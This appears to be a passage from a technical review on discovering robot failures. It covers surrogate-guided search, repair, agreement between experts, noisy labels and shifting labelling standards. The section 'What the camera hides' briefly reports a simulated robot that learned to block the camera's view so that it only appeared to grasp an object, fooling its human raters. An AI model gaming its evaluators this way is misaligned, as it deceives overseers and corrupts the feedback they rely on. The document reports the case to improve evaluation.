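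Another option is to search without a list and name the failure modes afterwards. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), Parashar and colleagues examined the failures of a simulated arm that had to grasp and lift a can. They concluded that visual clutter was the main cause. They also found two groups of failures, one with the camera shifted left and one with it shifted right, each with its own typical object position. With this approach, experts need to explain only the failures and can compare them side by side. But the search cannot target a kind of failure that nobody has named yet, and a pattern among the failures may be a coincidence. Repeating the failed runs without the clutter would test whether it was the main cause.

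### Repairing the robot

Parashar and colleagues also used a failure of the arm to repair its control program by supplying better demonstrations. This suits a diffusion policy, which imitates its training examples. If the arm fails whenever the block starts in one corner, people can record good runs from that corner and retrain the policy. Even when a joint limit causes the failure, new demonstrations may teach the arm a path that stays within the limit, if one exists.

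The tester then has to run the repaired scenario more than once, because one run before the repair and one after would prove very little. Even if the robot failed all three runs before the repair and passed all three afterwards, a useless repair would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing this pattern, given three failures in six runs.

Retraining can also change the robot's behaviour in scenarios unrelated to the failure. The old labels describe the old control program, so a surrogate fitted to them may now predict failures that no longer happen and miss new ones. The tester can keep the surrogate as a first guess for the new program, but should repeat some runs that passed before as well as those that failed.

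When a formula judges the runs, this cycle can continue automatically. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan optimised the design of a drone swarm, predicted how the drones could lose contact with one another, and used those failures to improve the design, repeating the process until they had a good solution. When an expert judges the runs, every round needs new labels, so it makes sense to collect several failures before retraining. Descriptions of the causes are then especially useful, because they can show which failures the same demonstrations might fix.

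### A general rule for learning and searching

Experts may want a search to find failures and also to improve its predictions of where other failures lie. Li and colleagues propose a general acquisition rule for balancing two such goals, and name failure discovery as one of its uses:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \big\{\beta\, I(s;(x,y)) - \mathbb{E}[h(y)]\big\}$$

The first term is the expected information about a quantity s, such as the location of the failure boundary. The second is the expected regret, where h(y) measures how far the outcome y falls short of what the tester wants. The weight β, called curiosity in the paper, determines how much regret the tester will accept in return for information.

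In a search for failures, h could be 0 for a careless run and 1 for an acceptable one. Suppose testing scenario A would yield 0.30 bits of information with a failure probability of 0.5, while testing B would yield 0.05 bits with a failure probability of 0.9. With β = 1, A scores 0.30 − 0.5 = −0.20 and B scores 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the rule picks B. With β = 2, A scores 2 × 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10 and B scores 2 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0, so it picks A. The choice changes at β = 1.6.

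Several established rules are special cases of this formula. Dropping the regret term leaves a rule that chooses purely for information, while dropping the information term and using a suitable h gives expected improvement, a standard rule of Bayesian optimisation. The user must still decide what the search is for, but the formula makes that decision explicit.

Li and colleagues derive the rule from active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience in which an agent acts both to gain information and to reach preferred outcomes. The derivation ignores any difference between the surrogate's beliefs and the truth, because the software has no access to the truth. This assumption is practical but risky when labels are few. After the cup's first two labels, the logit construction gave only a 0.6% chance that a speed of 0.7 was on the passing side. Under that estimate, a test there could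 yield at most about 0.05 bits about which side the speed is on. The rule would therefore give that test low priority, even though the prediction was wrong.

The main results come from other fields. In environmental monitoring, the rule reduced the risk of bad decisions by up to 39% compared with greedy sampling. In a search for drugs, it found an average of 9.75 new families of active molecules, while a greedy search found 2.00. The drug search resembles a search for varied failures because ten molecules from one family are worth less than ten from different families. Li and colleagues also applied the rule to design problems with unknown preferences, where the software had to learn both how to value outcomes and how to produce them. An expert who cannot state a standard in advance poses a similar problem, but these results do not show how well the rule would work with a person labelling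 robot runs.

### Pairing a cheap system with a costly one

In 2026, Parashar and colleagues returned to the problem they had studied in 2024, which was choosing tests for a system by using results from one that is easier to test. The easier-to-test system can be a simulator or an earlier version of the robot. Its scores are informative but biased, so the software uses them to adjust a prediction and doesn't treat them as the answer.

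To estimate the risk at a scenario x, the software draws nearby scenarios. For n of them it has both the surrogate's prediction ŷ for the costly system and the cheap system's score y. For k others it has only the cheap score. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - b\,y_i) + \frac{b}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j, \qquad b = \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

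Suppose n is 4, k is 12, and the covariance divided by the variance is 0.8, so b is 0.6. The surrogate predicts an average risk of 0.50 in the four paired scenarios. The cheap system's average risk is 0.40 in those four and 0.60 in the other twelve. The four were apparently easier than the rest of the neighbourhood, so the estimate rises to 0.50 + 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.62.

This method, called a control variate, reduces the random error of a local average. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the paper's derivation implies that the variance falls by a fraction ρ²k/(n + k). According to the paper's appendix, the method does not correct bias in the surrogate. If the surrogate's predictions are too optimistic everywhere, the adjusted estimate will have the same error.

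To vary the tests, the software groups the scenarios already tested into clusters. It favors candidates that lie far from every cluster or between two of them, then keeps those with an estimated risk above the failure threshold. It divides these into as many groups as there are tests in the next batch and picks one scenario from each. Variety here means different conditions rather than different causes of failure, because no expert scores the causes.

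The researchers tried this on four tasks, all with computed metrics.

| Task | Cheap system | Costly system | What the metric measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path | Playback of recorded traffic | Simulation that responds to the car | Time-to-collision |
| Grasping and lifting a can | One simulator | A second simulator with different visuals | Success or failure |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | Simulator | Real robot | Error in following the commands |
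| Detecting vehicles on the road | Synthetic copies of driving scenes | Real driving scenes | How well the detector covered the vehicles |

They report finding up to twice as many failures as the competing methods, but the gain varied. On the path-planning task, each method had 170 tests, the first 20 of them random. At one severity threshold, 32% of the new method's tests produced failures, compared with 27% for BAMS, which uses a Gaussian process to combine easy- and hard-to-obtain data, and at most 23% for random choice.

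The researchers ran 30 tests per method on the four-legged robot and repeated the comparison only twice. About 60% of the new method's tests produced failures, compared with 50% for BAMS, but this difference is within the variation between repetitions. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, which occurred in about 20% of the new method's tests and none of BAMS's. Two repetitions are too few to estimate the size of that gain.

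On the vehicle-detection task, the researchers removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. The spread in the last column is higher when the failures lie farther apart.

| Version | Tests with severity of at least 0.5 | Tests with severity of at least 0.7 | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| No cheap system, same number of samples | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |
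| Variety only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| No preference for new regions | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Same, without grouping each batch | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

Using the cheap system raised the share of failing tests from 14% to 24%. Without the preference for new regions and the grouping, the search found more failures, but they were much closer together. An engineer who needs many examples of one fault might prefer that version. The differences in the most severe failures are too small to support a conclusion.

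The cheap system helped much less with path planning, where its correlation with the surrogate's predictions was only about 0.15 in the failure regions. By the formula above, it could reduce the variance by at most 2%. For vehicle detection, the correlation was about 0.5, which allows a reduction of up to 25%. Measuring this correlation on a few paired runs therefore seems worthwhile before investing in a simulator for the search.

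The comparisons included a method based on the group's 2024 work, but not the expert-guided search from 2025. The researchers say they let the new method use other surrogates because methods based on Gaussian processes struggle with larger budgets and more complicated scenarios. This limitation matters more for a search with 170 automatic tests and 384 numbers per scenario than for one where an expert labels 40 runs of an arm with two or three settings.

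Since a formula judged every run, the experiments did not test how well the method works with an expert's labels. It could be adapted by using the expert's grades as the slow evaluation and a rough formula as the quick one. The formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to experts' rankings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average grade. If the Pearson correlation were similar, the formula could remove up to 81% of the variance in a local average of expert grades. A plain success label, with a correlation of 0.53, could remove up to 28%. Neither would help much with failures that both would miss, such as the finger in the water.

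## Inconsistent labels

An expert may accept a run on Monday and call the same recording careless on Thursday. Two experts may also disagree because one is stricter. A tester who sees only that two labels differ can't tell which happened, and this matters because extra labels average out changes of mind but don't resolve a disagreement about how strict to be.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs to which two experts give the same label. It looks too favourable when most runs are acceptable. Suppose two experts watch 40 runs of the cup, and each calls six of them careless, including four that both call careless. They agree on 36 runs, or 90%. But if each had handed out six "careless" labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 74.5% of the runs, because (6/40)² + (34/40)² = 0.745. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement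 beyond chance by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each expert had called 20 runs careless, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

The correction for chance can be large. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people graded the relevance of retrieved engineering documents as 0, 1 or 2. One pair agreed on 76.7% of items and another on 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. These kappas imply chance agreement of about 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second. The second figure is presumably higher because that pair gave one grade most of the time. For ordered grades, a weighted kappa is more informative. The quadratic version treats a disagreement between "good" and "careless" as four times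 as bad as one between "good" and "acceptable".

The tester can detect changes of mind by including a few old recordings in later sessions, unannounced, and comparing each expert's two labels. If an expert has a settled view of every run but records the opposite 10% of the time, they will repeat an earlier label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two such experts with the same views will also agree 82% of the time. So if experts agree with each other about as often as with themselves, recording mistakes are enough to explain the disagreement. If each repeats 95% of their own labels but they agree on only 75% of runs, they probably hold different standards. Comparing these rates requires more than a handful of recordings, because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from 52% to 96%.

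### Why adaptive search makes inconsistency worse

In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, using an algorithm that chose images and asked people to label them. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical image was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People labelled the images very inconsistently, and the attempt failed. Angluin and colleagues add that people are seldom consistent about exactly where a concept ends.

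A failure search that refines the boundary sends the expert the same kind of borderline case. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, describe experts whose error rate grows near the boundary θ by an upper limit:

$$P(\text{wrong label}\mid x) \le \tfrac12\big(1 - C\,|x-\theta|^{a}\big)$$

For the cup, take θ = 0.8, C = 5 and a = 1, and suppose the expert's error rate equals this limit. The expert is then wrong 50% of the time at a speed of 0.8, 25% of the time at 0.7 and never at 0.6 or below. If speeds were drawn at random, 10% of the labels would be wrong. But boundary refinement tests 0.5, 0.65, 0.725 and 0.7625, where the error rates are 0, 12.5%, 31% and 41%. The chance that all four labels are right is 36%.

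Wrong labels can also keep the search in the same place. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this noise-seeking and shows that it can affect any algorithm that asks for labels wherever it is uncertain. If the expert is equally likely to give either label at a speed of 0.8, the predicted probability there stays near one half no matter how many labels the expert gives, and a rule that only looks for probabilities near one half will keep choosing that speed.

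### What one wrong label does

The cup's first two labels were an accepted run at a speed of 0.2 and a careless one at 0.8. If the expert had looked away at the wrong moment and marked the run at 0.8 as acceptable, both severities in the logit construction would be −2.197. Multiplying by the inverse of K divides each by 1 + 0.301, which gives two weights of −1.689. At a speed of 0.7, the mean logit would then be −1.689 × (0.368 + 0.819) ≈ −2.00, and the predicted failure probability would drop from 0.88 to 0.02.

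| Surrogate | Failure probability at 0.7, correct label | Failure probability at 0.7, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Logit construction | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Logit construction, noise variance 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Probit classifier | 0.58 | 0.32 |

After the wrong label, the logit construction predicts no failures. Its highest failure probability is 0.11, at the two ends of the range. For such cases, Moss and colleagues have the failure-sampling rule draw scenarios in proportion to h(x), the predicted failure probability plus a small bonus for uncertainty. The chance that the next test is at a speed of 0.8 or above falls from about 42% to about 22%, hardly better than picking a speed at random.

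A later test at full speed might still reveal the careless runs, but it would not correct the prediction at 0.7. With this kernel and no noise term, the prediction at any speed depends only on the nearest test on each side. So if the expert correctly labels a run at 0.9 as careless, the failure probability at 0.7 stays at 0.02. With a noise variance of 0.5, the same label raises it from 0.11 to 0.28. A failure that occurs only at speeds close to 0.8, perhaps because the arm vibrates there, could go undetected for much longer.

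The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If the expert calls the runs at 0.2 and 0.8 careless, but is wrong about the first, the surrogate predicts failure at every speed. Failure sampling then draws from the whole range, and about four in five of its tests fall below 0.8, where a correct label contradicts the prediction. The false failure therefore leads to tests that expose it, though each one uses some of the budget.

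Accepted runs at 0.1 and 0.3 only partly correct the surrogate if it has no noise term. It fits the wrong label at 0.2 exactly, so it still predicts failure between 0.15 and 0.25. Boundary refinement may then run tests at the edges of this false failure region. Watching the original recording again would take two minutes and could reveal the labelling error.

### Allowing for wrong labels

The surrogate can treat each label as evidence that might be wrong. The simplest way is to add a flip rate r, the probability that the expert records the opposite of what they would normally say:

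$$P(\text{label "careless"}\mid x) = r + (1-2r)\,\Phi(f(x))$$

The probit link alone allows for inconsistent labels near the boundary, but not for slips far from it. At a severity of 3, it gives an "acceptable" label a probability of 0.1%, so one such label sharply lowers the estimated severity. Adding a flip rate of 2% raises the probability to 2.1%, which makes a slip a plausible explanation.

A flip rate helps only if other labels contradict the wrong one. With only the two cup labels, a flip rate of 10% raises the classifier's prediction at 0.7 from 0.32 to 0.35. Suppose instead that several neighbouring runs had already given a run at 0.8 a 90% probability of being careless. If an expert who is wrong 10% of the time then labels it "acceptable", the probability falls to 50% rather than to zero. A second, independent label of "careless" raises it back to 90%.

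The repeated recordings provide an estimate of the flip rate, r. An expert who repeats 82% of their labels has a flip rate of about 10%, if the slips on the two viewings are independent. The estimate will be too low if the expert remembers the first answer.

"Unsure" answers can show where the boundary is. The algorithm of Yan and colleagues repeatedly asks about points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the range. If the expert is unsure significantly less often at one quarter than at one half, the boundary must be nearer the middle, and the algorithm discards the lowest quarter. For the cup, it would compare speeds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then repeat this on the range from 0.25 to 1. The algorithm needs no pass-or-fail answers if the expert becomes steadily less sure towards the boundary. But if the expert is equally unsure over a wide range, "unsure" answers don't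 show where in that range the boundary lies.

This procedure needs more answers at each speed than a search with 40 labels can provide. A Gaussian process can make better use of a few labels by treating "unsure" as a middle grade between two cutpoints. That suits an expert who finds the run borderline, but not one whose view was blocked, so the form should include a field for the reason. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) estimates how often an expert will decline to answer and accounts for this when choosing the next question.

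The surrogate can have an "undecided" answer too. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that avoids noise-seeking by declining to predict only where the true labels are almost equally likely to go either way. For the cup, the tester could mark speeds around 0.8 as undecided after several mixed labels and then test other speeds. An engineer who needs a definite limit can set it below the undecided speeds.

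### Estimating each expert's errors

A distracted expert mislabels more runs than a careful one, and a single flip rate doesn't capture this difference. Dawid and Skene's method estimates separate error rates for each expert without needing the correct labels. It starts with a provisional label for every run, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each expert disagrees with it. It then recalculates the probability that each run was careless, giving more weight to experts with lower error rates. It repeats the counting and recalculation until the estimates stop changing.

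Suppose experts A and B each miss 10% of careless runs and wrongly object to 10% of acceptable ones. C misses 40% of careless runs but objects to only 5% of acceptable ones. One run in five is careless. If A and C call a run careless and B accepts it, the two possibilities have the following weights:

$$\text{careless: } 0.2\times0.9\times0.1\times0.6 = 0.0108, \qquad \text{acceptable: } 0.8\times0.1\times0.9\times0.05 = 0.0036$$

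The probability that the run was careless is therefore 75%. It would have been under 10% if C had also accepted the run. C misses many faults but rarely raises a false alarm, so C's objection is strong evidence.

The method needs at least three experts. Two experts can give only four combinations of labels for each run, which is too few to determine the rate of careless runs and two error rates for each expert. Even with three experts, 40 runs that include eight careless ones would give only rough estimates of how often each expert misses a fault. The method also assumes that the experts err independently, so it will treat a mistake they all make as the correct label.

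The tester can also build the experts into the surrogate. All of them share one severity function f, but each expert j has a personal limit c_j and a personal noise level τ_j:

$$P(\text{expert } j \text{ says "careless"}\mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)-c_j}{\tau_j}\right)$$

At a severity of 0.5, an expert with a limit of 0 and noise of 0.5 says "careless" 84% of the time. A more lenient colleague with a limit of 1 and the same noise says so 16% of the time. A third expert with a limit of 0 but noise of 2 says so 60% of the time, and their labels change the surrogate much less. The limits account for experts having different standards, and the noise levels account for experts changing their minds. The software must fix one expert's limit and noise level, because otherwise it could rescale every severity without changing any prediction. Estimating the other experts' values requires some runs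 that several experts have labelled.

### When repeated labels help

If three experts each err independently on 10% of runs, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two err on the same run:

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three experts each mislabel 10% of runs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of runs. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as one expert. Real experts are probably somewhere in between. If all experts mislabel the same 5% of runs and their remaining errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong on 5.8%, and adding more experts would not bring this below 5%.

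Similarly, asking one expert the same question again helps with random slips, but Angluin and colleagues point out that it is useless when the question always gets the same wrong answer. An expert who doesn't know that a light bump can crack the cup will accept the run every time. Showing the expert nearby runs or asking another expert may reveal the error.

Two experts can label each run and call in a third only when they disagree, as the engineers who graded robot runs for Valle and colleagues did. This gives the same answer as a majority vote of three. If each expert independently mislabels 10% of runs, the first two disagree on 18% of them, so each run needs an average of 2.18 labels instead of three.

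*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) generalises this approach. The system collects labels for an item until its confidence in the answer passes a threshold, up to a maximum number of labels so that hard items don't use up the budget. The maximum matters near the boundary, where an item can need many labels. If each label is wrong 37.5% of the time, as in the example at a speed of 0.75, a majority of five is still wrong 28% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would take about 25 labels.

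A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best expert in the group. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) work out when this happens for three people of unequal accuracy. By their formula, if three experts are right 75%, 80% and 85% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If their accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right only about 91% of the time, and the tester would do better to rely on the best expert alone.

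### Relabelling or running a new test

A tester could spend the time for a second label on a new run. The choice depends mainly on how much longer it takes to produce a run than to label it. On hardware, where each run takes ten minutes to prepare and two to watch, four hours are enough for 20 runs with one label each or 15 runs with three. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the tester should expect two wrong labels among the 20 runs and about 0.4 wrong majority labels among the 15. Three labels seem worth the loss of five runs. In simulation, 80 minutes of viewing cover 40 recordings once or about 18 with a tie-break rule, so repeat labels use up a much larger share of the runs.

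Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling existing examples with labelling new ones on 12 datasets, by flipping labels at random and training decision trees on the results. When a new example cost three times as much as a label and each label was right only 60% of the time, giving every example five labels worked better than giving each one label on 11 of the datasets and about equally well on the other. When new examples were free, the better choice depended on the data. On one dataset, relabelling 100 existing examples helped more than adding new ones if labels were right 60% of the time, but adding new ones helped more if there were only 50 existing examples and labels were right 80% of the time.

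A new test close to an earlier one can partly serve as a second label. If a Gaussian process has a length scale of 0.5, a label at 0.81 provides almost as much information about the run at 0.8 as another label at 0.8 would, and it also covers a new scenario. But if the labels differ, the tester won't know whether the expert made a mistake or the robot behaved differently. Relabelling the same recording avoids this ambiguity because the robot's behaviour is the same both times.

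Later work shows that the best choice also depends on what the labels are for. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study how to find the more accurate of two classifiers and prove that, with a large enough budget, labelling more items once each is best. Collecting three labels per item increases the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, but the same budget then covers only a third as many items, which makes the random error √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large. For smaller budgets, a numerical search over nearly five billion configurations found no exception.

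Dorner and Hardt's result applies to choosing between two surrogates, since each predicts pass or fail. If recordings are easy to collect, the tester should spread the labels over as many held-out runs as possible. The result doesn't carry over to hardware runs, because they list unlabelled data that is hard to collect among the exceptions.

Labelling each example once has also worked well in other studies. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times. Dorner and Hardt cite it as evidence that, with realistic errors, more examples are better than repeated labels for fine-tuning language models. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when people rated twice as many documents once each.

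If the tester does relabel, the choice of runs matters. Sheng and colleagues first tried relabelling the examples with the most evenly split labels. This rule relabelled a few examples repeatedly and never relabelled those whose first labels agreed but were wrong. They then measured label uncertainty with a beta distribution, which takes the number of labels into account. Under this measure, the chance that the majority label is wrong is 25% after one label, 31% after a two-to-one split and 6% after three matching labels. They also tried the model's own uncertainty, and a combination of the two.

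| Which examples got further labels | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| All in turn | 73.7% |
| Those with uncertain labels | 76.4% |
| Those with uncertain predictions | 78.8% |
| Those with both | 79.5% |

These figures apply when every label has the same 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Experts who find borderline runs harder to judge don't meet that condition, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge.

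In a failure search, the labels most worth checking are those that contradict a confident prediction. If the surrogate gave the run at 0.8 a 95% chance of being careless but the expert accepted the run, someone should watch the recording again. The combined score would rank this run low because the prediction is confident, but the tester can easily find such labels using the stored predictions. The tester should also recheck a few unsurprising labels, because correcting only those that contradict the surrogate would make it look more accurate than it is.

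### When to keep the disagreement

Majority votes and error rates assume that each run has one correct label. Suppose a nurse who works with frail patients consistently calls any cup speed above 0.6 careless, while a technician consistently sets the limit at 0.8. Between 0.6 and 0.8, a surrogate fitted to their pooled labels predicts a failure probability near one half. Boundary refinement will therefore keep testing in that range, although more runs cannot settle what the robot ought to do.

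Asking the two experts to discuss a few disputed runs helps the tester tell whether one of them made a mistake or they apply different standards. If the technician says "I didn't see the finger in the water", the label was a mistake, and the tester can correct it. If both experts saw everything and stand by their verdicts, the tester should keep both labels and record the reasons.

Adding experts may not produce a consensus. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated groups of people annotating images. Average agreement scores rose steeply with the first few annotators and levelled off after about six to eight. Agreement was highest when a large majority followed one convention and a single person dissented, and lower when the group was split into several "schools of thought". A high score may therefore mean only that the tester recruited mostly people who share a convention, such as technicians.

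If the aim is to learn how opinions are distributed, collecting many labels per item can be the better use of a budget, as *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated two AI models and made one match the human ratings less well by randomizing 30% of its responses. They needed 5,000 ratings to show the difference by comparing majority votes, but only 1,000 by comparing the spread of opinion, with 100 people rating each of ten conversations. On a dataset of social media comments, comparing majority votes required only one rating per comment.

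They also show why the tester should record who gave each label. One strict person who rates 20 comments pushes all 20 ratings in the same direction, so they carry less information than 20 ratings from different people. On the comments dataset, 500 ratings seemed to be enough to compare majority votes when the analysis didn't account for this. The number rose to 2,500 when the analysis kept each group of raters together.

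Few robot testers can recruit 100 experts, but a tester with two or three can still keep each expert's standard separate. If the experts rank runs in the same order and differ only in strictness, one surrogate with a separate limit for each expert is enough. If the nurse worries about speed and the technician about grip, each needs a separate severity function and enough labels to fit it. The tester can then search for runs that either expert would reject, or use the nurse's standard for a robot that will work on her ward. Runs that only one of them rejects are useful for revising the written criteria.

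## Biased labels and shifting standards

Extra labels average out an expert's random mistakes, but not errors that all go in the same direction. If the cup hides the gripper's finger from the only camera, every expert who watches the video will accept the run. A gradual change in one expert's standard is just as hard to notice, because each label still looks reasonable while the failure boundary moves.

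### Standards that shift with the share of failures

A failure search changes the mix of runs an expert sees. Early runs are mostly acceptable, but if the search works, many later ones are careless. The expert's standard might shift as the mix changes. When Moss and colleagues searched for failures of their runway detector, more than half of the tests failed, but a program judged them by the same standard throughout.

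In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For half the participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. These participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to answer consistently, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. It also appeared in judgements of threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

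In another of these studies, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and participants became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. This study had only 22 participants, but it is the most similar to a failure search, in which failures also become more common.

Research on visual search suggests the opposite. People who look for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, miss a larger share of them than people who look for common ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The paper combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications and finds that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other items about equally well, but wanted more evidence before reporting one.

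Suppose an observer misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other images. If they start requiring more evidence before reporting a target, and so miss 35% of targets, their false alarm rate falls to about 1.5%. This assumes the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for images with and without targets. The average shift in the combined studies was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. This is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

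*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason for the contradiction. The researchers analysed the answers of 51 people who judged whether dots were blue, with and without feedback after each answer on whether it was right. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the in-between dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms.

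Applied to robot runs, these results predict the following changes in how often an expert calls a borderline run careless.

| | Failures become rarer, as after a repair | Failures become more common, as during a search |
|---|---|---|
| Expert gets no feedback | More often | Less often |
| Expert gets feedback after each label | Less often | More often |

Experts label runs because no formula gives the right answer, so they usually get no feedback on their labels and will probably become more lenient as the search succeeds. Software that showed after each label whether the surrogate agreed could make them stricter instead. Both predictions are inferred from studies of how people judge dots, shapes and X-ray images, rather than from studies of robots.

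Trained experts may also behave differently from volunteers. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reported fractures more readily when fractures were common, while novices did the reverse, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). Caruso and colleagues also describe *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, in which both experts and novices were more reluctant to report cancerous cells when these were rare, but only if they got feedback. Without feedback, rarity had no significant effect. It seems wiser to measure how an expert's standard shifts than to assume the direction.

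### How far a limit could move

Range-frequency theory gives a rough idea of how large the drift could be. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe it as one influential explanation of the effect that Levari and colleagues found. According to the theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the items around it. For the speed of the cup, this can be written as

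$$J(x) = w\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1-w)\,F(x)$$

Here F(x) is the share of recent runs that were slower than x, and w is the weight on the extremes. If w = 0.5 and the first speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a run at 0.8 has a J of 0.8. The expert calls any run with a higher J careless. Later the search concentrates on speeds between 0.6 and 1. The expert still remembers the slow runs, but only half of the recent ones were slower than 0.8, so J drops to 0.65 at that speed. A run now has to reach a speed of about 0.89 before J is 0.8 again, so the expert's speed limit has risen even though what they mean by "careless" hasn't changed.

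Mixing in random speeds reduces this drift only modestly. The limit still moves to 0.87 if a quarter of the later runs use random speeds, and to 0.85 if half do. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari later reduced or removed the effect on the dots by widening the range of the rarer category. In a search, acceptable runs become the rarer category, so showing the expert a few exceptionally careful runs might help.

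The opposite drift could make a repair look less successful than it was. Suppose a repair raises the highest safe speed from 0.8 to 0.9, which halves the share of careless runs from 20% to 10% if all speeds are equally common. Seeing fewer failures, the expert becomes stricter and objects to everything above 0.85. The expert then labels 15% of runs careless, which hides half of the improvement. To avoid this, the tester can mix recordings from before and after the repair in one session without telling the expert which are which.

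### What the camera hides

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

Training had reinforced whatever looked good on video. A failure search only tests the robot, so this danger is smaller until engineers use the labels to repair the robot. If they retrain the arm on runs the expert accepted, runs with a finger hidden behind the cup will count as good examples.

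When an expert accepts a run because its fault is hidden, the search moves away from similar scenarios, even without retraining, as it does after any wrongly accepted run. A second expert watching the same video will not correct the label.

Even a careful judge will miss a fault that is out of view, so it makes sense to record several angles and show them side by side, which takes no extra viewing time. Many test setups already have several cameras. In *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a public service for testing control programs on real robots, single-arm robots have one camera pointing down at the table, one on the wrist and one at the side.

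Physically checking some of the accepted runs is better still. Weighing the cup before and after a run reveals a spill on the far side of the table, but not a finger in the water. If the tester inspects ten randomly chosen accepted runs and finds nothing wrong, as many as 26% of accepted runs could still have a hidden fault, at 95% confidence.

### Knowing what to expect

After the first two labels for the cup, the logit construction gave a run at 0.7 an 88% chance of being careless, although the expert would normally accept that run. Suppose the expert sees this figure before watching, hesitates, and labels the run careless. The predicted failure boundary moves to 0.45, whereas an unbiased label would have moved it to 0.75. Because the surrogate's own prediction influenced the label it is now fitted to, its next predictions will be wrong with more confidence.

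In recent robot evaluations, researchers have tried to prevent this kind of error by blinding evaluators, which means withholding information that could influence them. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions compared seven control programs in 612 pairs of runs. For each pair, the evaluator set up a scene, chose a task, and ran two programs one after the other, knowing only the programs' server addresses. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes and factories.

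In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute hid from evaluators which program was controlling the robot. Evaluators ran every program from the same starting position, in random order, before moving on to the next position. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases, and with the original answers to detailed questions, such as whether the robot had dropped an apple, in 6.25%. These rates are low, but a recheck can't detect an error that both groups make.

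Anonymous labels stop working if the evaluator learns to recognise them. After ten trials, an operator may notice that "program B" is clumsy and judge its next run accordingly. *Mulligan* (2026) therefore reshuffles the labels for every starting position. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) rotates the order of the programs within each block of tests. Fatigue can also affect judgement, and *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes a procedure with breaks between groups of typically four to eight anonymous programs.

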